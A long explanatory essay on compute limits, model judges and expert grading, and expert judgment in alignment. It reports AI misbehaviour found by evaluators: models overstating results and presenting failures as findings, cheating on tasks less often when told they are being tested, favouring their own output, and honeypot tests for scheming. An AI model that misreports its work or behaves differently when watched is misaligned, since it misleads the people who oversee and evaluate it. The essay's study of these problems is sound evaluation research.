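*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) contains the most specific forecast. It uses 1,058 research papers to estimate how much compute each improvement had taken. In theory, halving a model's error takes at least 16 times as much compute. On ImageNet, the factor estimated from researchers' reported hardware was about 16,000.

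The best ImageNet model at the time had an error rate of 11.5 percent and had cost about $1 million to train. Reducing the error rate to 5 percent would take 10^28 FLOP and $100 billion, on the more optimistic of two projections. Thompson and colleagues considered such costs prohibitive and concluded that deep learning could not reach such targets without far more efficient methods.

The narrow forecast has held up fairly well. In the 2025 comparison of DINOv3 with its rivals, the three leading vision models still misclassified 10.5 to 11.6 percent of ImageNet images, though wrong or ambiguous labels may account for some of those errors. The paper also predicted that compute would soon constrain a range of applications, but general progress did not stall. Developers found some of the better methods that the paper had called for, and they were willing to spend sums that it had treated as out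 of the question. OpenAI plans to spend a total of $97 billion on training in 2026 and 2027.

Other researchers focused on cost. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) cites a 2022 report by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, among others, for the argument that demand for compute was growing much faster than hardware was improving. Before 2010, the compute used in training doubled about every 20 months, roughly in step with hardware. From 2010 to 2015, it doubled about every 6 months, so developers had to buy more machines and run them for longer. Costs rose as predicted, but they limit training only if developers can't or won't pay them, and investors have so far continued to provide the money.

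Epoch AI was more optimistic in 2024. It examined power, chips and data as possible limits on the growth of training runs, and judged that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 to reach that size, somewhat faster than the recent pace. A smaller run in 2030 would not by itself prove the forecast wrong, because developers may choose not to train at the largest feasible scale.

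### How to measure a better algorithm

Developers can get the same result with less compute by using more efficient training methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period, and the two gains multiply.

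*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) points out that how much compute a new method seems to save depends on the chosen level of performance. An old method can reach an easy target with modest extra compute, so the new method seems to save little. The old method would need an enormous amount of extra compute to reach a hard target, so the new method gets nearly all the credit for reaching it.

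Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided picking a single target. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale by fitting

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can compare models that have no benchmark in common. It gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65.

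The second step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, where the models in each family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

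With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the leading ones. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with less compute by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This is the source of the estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

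On the central estimate, better recipes account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units by which the leading models improve each year. The remaining 0.25 would require about 4.4 times as much compute each year, close to the actual growth in the largest runs.

"Algorithmic" is a broad label here. A recipe includes the training data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of gains in their small-scale experiments. It also includes training a model to reason at length before it answers. F counts only the compute used in training, so some of the sixfold gain may come from using more compute when people run the model.

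Better algorithms also don't always save compute at every scale. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, may help much more in large runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this affects measured efficiency gains. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, the gain is about 3.3-fold. But if the company used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might need just 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5-fold. In this example, part of the improvement appears only when the company also uses more compute, so the algorithm and the compute are partly complements.

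### Sparse models, distillation and longer reasoning

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token to only a few of them. Training compute depends on the parameters that each token uses, so N in C ≈ 6ND becomes the number of active parameters. A model with 800 billion parameters that uses an eighth of them for each token takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens, compared with 4.8 × 10^25 for a dense model of the same total size, which uses every parameter for each token. Chips still have to hold all 800 billion parameters in memory, and the sparse model will not be quite as good as the dense one.

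Sparse models also need more text. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guesses that a model this sparse trains best on 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter, three to six times Chinchilla's ratio. If so, sparsity saves compute partly by using more data.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" model. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from the token that came next. If a text reads "she sat on the sofa", the model learns to raise the probability of "sofa" and lower that of everything else. A teacher might give 60 percent to "sofa" and 35 percent to "couch", so the student also learns that the two words are nearly interchangeable here. The student therefore learns more from each token and can do well with fewer parameters. Kim and colleagues used distillation to fit most of the benefit of eight models into one. But training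 the teacher also takes compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because those models' training compute doesn't include the teacher's. Distillation saves the most compute when one large teacher serves many students or when the student will answer a great many questions.

Developers can also improve answers by having the model reason for longer at run time. The table shows how much this can add by comparing the pretraining loss of OpenAI's o1 and o3 on a sample of OpenAI's code with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks. The figures are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

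| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 (larger pretrained model) | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o from better pretraining, less than half of what o3 gained from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more run-time compute and long written reasoning within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. One test that showed no acceleration gave models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, which may have limited how much they could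 benefit from extra run-time compute.

Longer reasoning shifts computation from training to use. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. Fifty billion such answers would take 10^26 FLOP, as much as a very large training run. Longer reasoning therefore saves compute for a developer with few users but may increase the total for one with a billion.

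### The loss records of 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second. METR, the evaluation organization that published their analysis, now estimates that the decline sped up 4- to 10-fold, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

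The exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, starting with GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but OpenAI acknowledges that the code sample is small. These concerns don't easily explain the size of the recent drop, from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

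Anthropic responded on December 4 with its own record. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November, an internal model had reached 0.225, a pace of about 0.043 a year. That is roughly double the earlier pace, but it relies on an unreleased model, while METR's fit for OpenAI excludes OpenAI's unreleased model. The two companies also measure loss on different text, so their loss levels are not comparable.

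Neither record shows how much compute the models used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would help distinguish gains due to better methods from gains due to larger runs.

Anthropic co-founder Kaplan wrote in the post accompanying the company's record that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, used less than 10^26 FLOP by Anthropic's count, which includes reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that many used far less, according to 机器之心. California and New York both chose 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for regulating the most advanced models, which shows that lawmakers expected capability to track compute closely.

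Nesov points out that Anthropic said "most", so its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The claim also covers only Anthropic's own models, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. We therefore can't assume that OpenAI's loss fell for the same reason.

The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) offers a different explanation for OpenAI's curve in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements, and then used compute it had already bought but couldn't previously use well. The sudden drop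 would therefore reflect two or more years of delayed ordinary progress.

The timing supports the catch-up explanation, as does the flat stretch before the rapid fall, when OpenAI's models improved mainly through post-training. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Anthropic had no comparable gap, and its loss curve bends less. Still, catching up at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. Delayed work probably accounts for much of the sevenfold figure, and real acceleration for some of it. A backlog can be used only once, so the catch-up explanation will become much less plausible if the rapid fall continues through 2027.

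Capability did not jump when the loss fell. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a break in early 2026. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. They hypothesize that progress on this skill raised benchmark scores during the years when OpenAI's loss was flat, which would hide the break. If they are right, developers improved models through run-time reasoning while pretraining stalled, then returned to pretraining when it began to work again.

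### Why compute still limits developers

A sixfold gain in efficiency lets a developer match last year's $1 billion model for about $170 million, but that model would be a year out of date. Spending the full $1 billion on the new training methods produces a better model, and a developer that kept the savings would fall behind competitors that didn't. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 15 times the level that most of its 2026 models stayed under. Anthropic has postponed that run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

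The size of the final training run has become a poor measure of how much compute a developer needs, partly because efficiency research itself takes compute. Researchers have to test new methods in many trial runs, and most of the methods presumably fail. Thompson and colleagues had already suggested that algorithmic gains may depend on growing compute budgets. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, but still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

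The substitutions for other inputs add to this demand:

| Scarce input | What developers used instead | Example of the compute involved |
|---|---|---|
| Image labels | Captions from the web | About 74,000 GPU-hours for the largest transformer version of CLIP |
| Fresh text | A larger model trained on less text | 3.7 times the compute with a quarter of Chinchilla's text |
| Text in useful forms | Web pages rewritten by a model | 14,700 GPU-hours for FinePhrase |
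| Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 5.3 million generated answers for DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
| Expert grading | A model judge with a rubric | About 630,000 graded rewrites at Vanguard |

Some of these conversions, such as replacing human raters with a model, add almost nothing to a large developer's compute use. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and reads 1,000 tokens for each comparison, a million comparisons take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or two-millionths of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

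Practice takes much more computing power, because the model has to generate many long attempts. By Barber and Denain's figures, compute accounts for 55 to 92 percent of what a lab usually spends on a task in a practice environment. Reinforcement learning once took very little compute compared with pretraining, but according to an estimate in a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, it took almost as much for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5.

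Developers are committing huge sums to meet this demand. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's securities filing of November 2 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, which a company with spare capacity would have no reason to sign. The long-term commitments are weaker evidence of scarcity, since they also cover compute for serving customers and reflect expectations about future sales.

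New chips provide some relief. Training can use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit numbers but which chips usually process about twice as fast. On Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Nesov, 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast. The same number of FLOP can therefore take very different amounts of chip time, which is another reason FLOP counts are an imperfect measure of scarcity.

Power is harder to replace. According to the forecast in the same comment on time horizons, training runs would keep growing until 2026, when AI companies would have one-gigawatt campuses, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. If a training run used one such campus and chips did not become more efficient, then after four more years of 3.4-fold annual growth a run would need about 134 gigawatts, which nobody is likely to build for one run. Further growth at this rate would have to come mostly from more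 efficient chips and longer runs.

### The verdict on computing power

Computing power remains a bottleneck. The most pessimistic predictions failed because developers spent far more than forecasters had thought reasonable and learned to get more from each operation. But total computing use still grew as capability rose, and at least one leading developer was still paying a premium for extra capacity in late 2026.

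Compute now limits single training runs less than it limits the work around them, including experiments, practice and run-time reasoning. Reaching a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper, so a developer content to stay a year or two behind may soon have all the compute it needs. Developers at the frontier have so far used each saving to run more experiments and build larger models. Researchers still have to choose which experiments to use the chips for. McCandlish expects AI to do more of this research, which could bring savings faster but would also use the same chips.

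## Expert judgment in evaluating models

Researchers running experiments need to know which one produced the better model. A program can check some answers, such as formal proofs, at little cost. But a qualified person has to read a legal memo or a research plan to judge it, which is slow and expensive. Developers therefore leave much of the grading to a language model, called a model judge.

### How a model judge works

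The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a model judge as a function:

verdict = J(x, C)

Here x is the work to grade, such as one answer or a pair of answers, and C is the context the judge receives with it, such as the question and the grading instructions. The verdict can be pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two answers. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, filter synthetic data and score answers in reinforcement learning.

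A finer scale doesn't necessarily make a score more informative. In the ELITR-Bench test, GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but human ratings of those answers differed only between three groups of scores (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10). *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a study of question answering about meetings, used a three-point scale for this reason.

To test a model that grades answers, researchers have people grade some of the same answers and count how often the grades match. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* cites a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80 percent of the time. This was a good result because two people agreed with each other about as often. A model can't consistently match people who disagree with each other, so its agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often they agree.

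Experts agree less often about professional work. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI had experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare models' work with that of other professionals, without telling them which was which. Two experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with an expert 66 percent of the time.

The 5-point gap in agreement understates the difference in accuracy. The calculation used for InstructGPT's raters implies that experts who agree with each other 71 percent of the time are each right about 82 percent of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with an expert only about 82 percent of the time. A judge that agrees with experts 66 percent of the time is right about 75 percent of the time, so it makes about 25 mistakes per 100 comparisons, compared with about 18 for an expert.

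Raw agreement can also look high simply because one verdict is rare. If two graders each reject 10 percent of answers at random, they agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. Researchers often correct for this with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 0 for graders who agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 for graders who always agree. If the two graders in this example agreed 91 percent of the time, κ would be 0.5.

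### Biases and wrong rankings

Some mistakes by model judges are systematic. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites findings that these judges favor longer answers, answers with lists, and their own output, regardless of quality. Lee and colleagues found with PaLM 2 that the order of the answers can also affect the verdict, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that the wording of the prompt can too.

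Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied language models' preference for their own output in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from those of other models and people more often than chance. Fine-tuning models to get better at this increased their preference for their own text roughly in proportion. Hiding the author's name from a model acting as judge may therefore not be enough to prevent this bias.

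Even an accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and passes any model's answer that matches its own. Model X is right on the same 80 questions and 5 others, and Model Y is right on the same 80 and 15 others. The judge passes 95 of Model X's answers, including 15 wrong ones, and 85 of Model Y's, so it ranks X higher even though Y got 10 more questions right.

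| | Truly correct | Matches the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 85 | 95 |
| Model Y | 95 | 85 |

Model X agrees with the judge on the 80 questions that both got right and the 15 that both got wrong. Model Y is better, but it loses a point every time it correctly answers a question that the judge got wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge always ranks better models lower on yes-or-no questions when the tested models get right everything that the judge does. In a more realistic test, they had Llama 3 70B, which scores 79 percent on MMLU, judge ten leading models on that exam. Much of the resulting ranking was wrong, though it was not fully reversed.

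In the worst case, a judge that agrees with the truth 85 percent of the time can reliably rank only models whose true scores differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by a few points or less. To guarantee the right order for models 2 points apart, the judge would need to agree with the truth more than 99 percent of the time.

### Why a judge can at best halve the expert grading

A small sample of expert grades can correct a judge's bias, much as a small sample of human ratings can correct AI preference labels. Dorner and colleagues worked out how much expert grading this can save. Their main result rests on four assumptions:

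- Every answer either passes or fails, and the experts' grades count as the truth.
- The experts grade a random sample of answers, and the judge can grade as many as the developer likes.
- The corrected score has to be right on average, whatever mistakes the judge makes.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model gives a good answer. This represents a new model that is at least as good as its judge, on tasks where grading an answer is about as hard as producing one.

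The argument then has four steps:

1. Start with the experts' average grade on the sample, and use the judge to check whether the sample was unusually easy or hard:

 estimate = experts' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose the experts pass 92 percent of the sample, and the judge passes 83 percent of the sample but only 80 percent of all answers. The sample was probably slightly easier than the full set. With a weight of λ = 0.5 on the judge's evidence, the estimate is 92 + 0.5 × (80 − 83) = 90.5 percent.

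2. Work out how much this helps. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' grades, the best choice of λ makes each expert grade worth up to 1/(1 − ρ²) grades without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data.

3. Find the largest possible correlation. A good model rarely fails, so a useful judge has to find a few bad answers among many good ones. If the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, it can catch every bad answer only by also failing an equal number of good ones. Half of its "fail" verdicts are then wrong. The proof covers all the other ways the judge's mistakes could fall, and shows that ρ² is never more than 0.5.

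4. Put this into the formula. The gain is at most 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so a developer needs at least half as many expert grades as before, however many answers the judge grades.

If a model gives good answers 90 percent of the time and the judge is also right 90 percent of the time, the judge makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 answers. Without a judge, measuring the model's score to within 3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes about 380 expert grades.

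| The judge's 100 mistakes per 1,000 answers | ρ² | Value of each expert grade | Expert grades needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are good answers that it fails | 0.44 | 1.8 | about 210 |
| Half are good answers that it fails, half bad answers that it passes | 0.20 | 1.25 | about 310 |
| All are bad answers that it passes | – | 1 | about 380 |

The judge in the last row passes everything. It agrees with the experts 90 percent of the time but provides no information, so a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving.

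A few hundred grades is not many, but the number rises quickly with the precision required. To measure the same model to within half a point, experts would have to grade about 13,800 answers, or 7,700 with the best judge in the table. They also have to grade a new sample for each new model, because a judge's bias can vary between models.

In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested several judges on MMLU and used GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons graded by experts. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain slightly exceeded 2 for a model 5 points less accurate, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

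The limit doesn't apply when grading is much easier than doing the task, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialized grader. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could raise the gain to as much as 4. The result is about measuring a model's average score, so it doesn't conflict with the success of model judges in training, where scattered errors do little harm.

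The same mathematics applies to human graders. If crowdworkers' majority vote is less accurate than the model they grade, their labels can at best halve the number of expert grades needed. As models improve, this limit applies to more of the people who could once have graded them.

### Teaching a judge to grade like an expert

A better judge would raise the limit, so several teams have tried to copy expert graders. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how the company Forum AI does this:

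1. Senior practitioners grade the same model outputs and explain their reasoning. Across all its fields, the company has spent several hundred hours on such interviews.
2. Staff turn the explanations into written standards, and revise them until other experts can apply them consistently.
3. A separate group of experts uses the standards to label a set of examples. A senior expert settles disagreements.
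4. Engineers adjust a model judge until its labels match the experts' about as well as the experts' labels match each other, or until it stops improving.

The company tested the method on AI answers about the news. Two experts who had not helped write the standards sorted the cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.83, on a scale similar to κ. They also marked whether answers were politically neutral (0.72). They agreed less about which way the non-neutral answers leaned (0.65, just under the company's minimum of 0.67).

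Goldfarb and colleagues then compared their judge with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which wrote their own rubrics for source quality. The agents had example answers but no expert labels.

| Agreement with experts | Expert-guided judge | Claude Code's rubric | Codex's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking individual sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting bad sources (κ) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
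| Ranking whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

Expert guidance clearly helped, but Forum AI was testing its own method, and the comparison favored that method. The experts had labeled the sources using written standards, and the agents had to guess the definitions in them, while the expert-guided judge was given them. Even with those definitions, the judge's correlation with the experts on whole answers was only 0.37. One possible reason is that many answers cite a similar mix of sources, so small errors are enough to change their ranking.

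Written standards don't always help. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, could reproduce the scores that nine experts gave business proposals based on patents, for qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. Without any information about the expert, the model matched the expert's score exactly between 2 and 34 percent of the time, depending on the expert. Fine-tuning on a few of an expert's scores raised the best result to 46 percent.

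The team also added information about each expert through model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters. Adding the expert's job and experience helped in most cases. But when the team also added the expert's own scoring criteria, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, rose for one and stayed the same for one. Most of the drops were under 5 points, and the test sets were small, so the result for any single expert is weak evidence.

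Lin and colleagues suggest that much of expert judgment relies on knowledge that experts can't fully put into words. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some of the criteria may have been rationalizations. Wu's experiment, in which people readily justified choices they had not made, makes this plausible. A larger model might also have made better use of the criteria.

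The two studies are compatible. Forum AI's standards had gone through many rounds of discussion and revision, and a source's type is fairly objective. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, used each expert's unrevised account of judgments that depend on outside knowledge and values. An expert's reasoning can therefore become a usable standard, but this can take hundreds of hours, and Goldfarb and colleagues say the standards have to be rebuilt for every new field.

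Copying an expert is also worthwhile only if the expert is reliable. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is trustworthy where events follow regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A doctor often learns whether a diagnosis was right, but someone who judges which research directions are promising may wait years to find out, and never learns what the rejected ones would have produced.

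### Evaluations that still needed people in 2026

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, grading them by the standard it sets for employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the criteria.

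Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count that as a failure because if an employee had submitted any of this work, someone would have had to reject or revise it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The report would have earned credit on a rubric item for having a key finding, and only a reader who understood the experiment would have noticed the mistake.

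Epoch AI automated one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, so the staff dropped the task from the evaluation and began using AI for it in their daily work. Hong and colleagues note that this kind of evaluation takes more work than most standard benchmarks.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a second round of tests in November, none of the six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so using a model as the judge could have hidden the shortfall.

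Automatic measurements and human reading can also complement each other. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Their write-ups overstated the results. The researchers could tell because they could compare the results with a known method, which would not be possible for a truly new problem.

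*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two research questions that researchers had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two studies are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers may prefer their own approach. But they were among the few people who knew each problem well enough to judge the work quickly.

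In software, even a good automatic check misses much of what experts look for. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests, so a score based on tests alone would have overstated the number of usable fixes about twofold.

Repeating a human evaluation is difficult too. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares models with experts on executives' decisions, calls human evaluation the best way to assess open-ended work. But another group of graders would give somewhat different scores, and once the original experts are no longer available, the organizers can't add a new model without repeating the whole study. New models appear every few months, so the results go out of date quickly.

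METR has the same difficulty with longer tasks, and wrote in the title of its November update that relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It can pay several people to try an hour-long task, but doing the same for a task that takes months would be extremely expensive. For some tasks in the update, METR only estimated the human time.

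METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations and grading arguments are two of the jobs that a model would have to take over to substitute for experts.

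### When models recognize a test

A grader can judge only the behavior a test brings out, and a model that recognizes the test may behave differently elsewhere. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

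Anthropic can read some of a model's internal activity. In its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, these readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

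A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and used one unusual test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

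OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found an error in the opposite direction. All six models studied behaved worse in safety tests than in similar situations during real use. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was about improved its results when the description was right and worsened them when it was wrong. A model that misunderstands the purpose of a test can therefore look less safe than it is.

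More realistic tests can keep at least some current models from recognizing that they are being tested. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) placed its tests in codebases that Google's alignment researchers actually use. Gemini models rarely recognized these as tests. When they did, the cause was usually a prompt that encouraged the model to think about its situation, rather than the setting. Building such a test takes someone who knows what real work in the field looks like.

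### Hours, skill or agreement

Expert hours are the easiest of the three to buy. A few hundred expert grades are enough for a rough measurement of one model, and companies such as Mercor can supply far more. Hours become a constraint when a developer needs to distinguish between nearly equal models, or when each task takes a person weeks. Using a model as a judge helps, but if the models being evaluated are at least as good as the judge, it can't reduce the expert grading needed by more than half.

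The skill needed to judge a model's work is scarce, and it becomes scarcer as models improve. Many people can tell that a chart is cluttered, but far fewer can tell that an experiment's main finding came from a setting that was too low. For new research, perhaps only people who have studied the same question can judge the work quickly, and developers often most want those people to spend their time on research.

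How much experts agree limits what more of their time and skill can achieve. Adding graders helps when experts disagree because each makes occasional mistakes, but if they value different things, it can only show how opinion is divided, not establish a right answer. Forum AI's last resort in such cases is a majority vote, which produces a label for training the judge but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

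Model judges have removed much of the need for expert graders on everyday tasks and for models well below the frontier. At the frontier, expert judgment is still scarce, which most clearly limits measurement. Its effect on progress is harder to show, because models improved quickly in 2026 even as evaluators struggled to keep up. But a developer choosing between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on benchmark scores would have thought them roughly equal and missed the 17-point difference that Epoch AI's staff found by reading the models' work.

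## Expert judgment in aligning models

Evaluation measures how well a model does a task, but alignment also requires someone to settle what the model should do. Alignment therefore relies on people to say what is wanted, judge whether a model does it, and hold the authority to decide.

Suppose an insurer lets an AI agent handle claims. Someone has to decide how much longer honest customers may wait so that the company can catch more fraud, and someone has to notice if the agent rejects complicated claims because simple ones are faster to process. Someone also needs the right to change the rules, overrule the agent or switch it off.

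More compute and data can help detect whether the agent rejects too many complicated claims, because this is a question of fact and more checks can bring the estimate closer to the truth. There is no such fact to find about how to trade off fraud against delay. A model can learn to predict what customers, managers and regulators would say about the trade-off, but if they disagree, even a perfect prediction only describes the disagreement. Authority is even less a prediction problem, because a model that could forecast every decision of the company's board could make those decisions only if the directors chose to delegate them.

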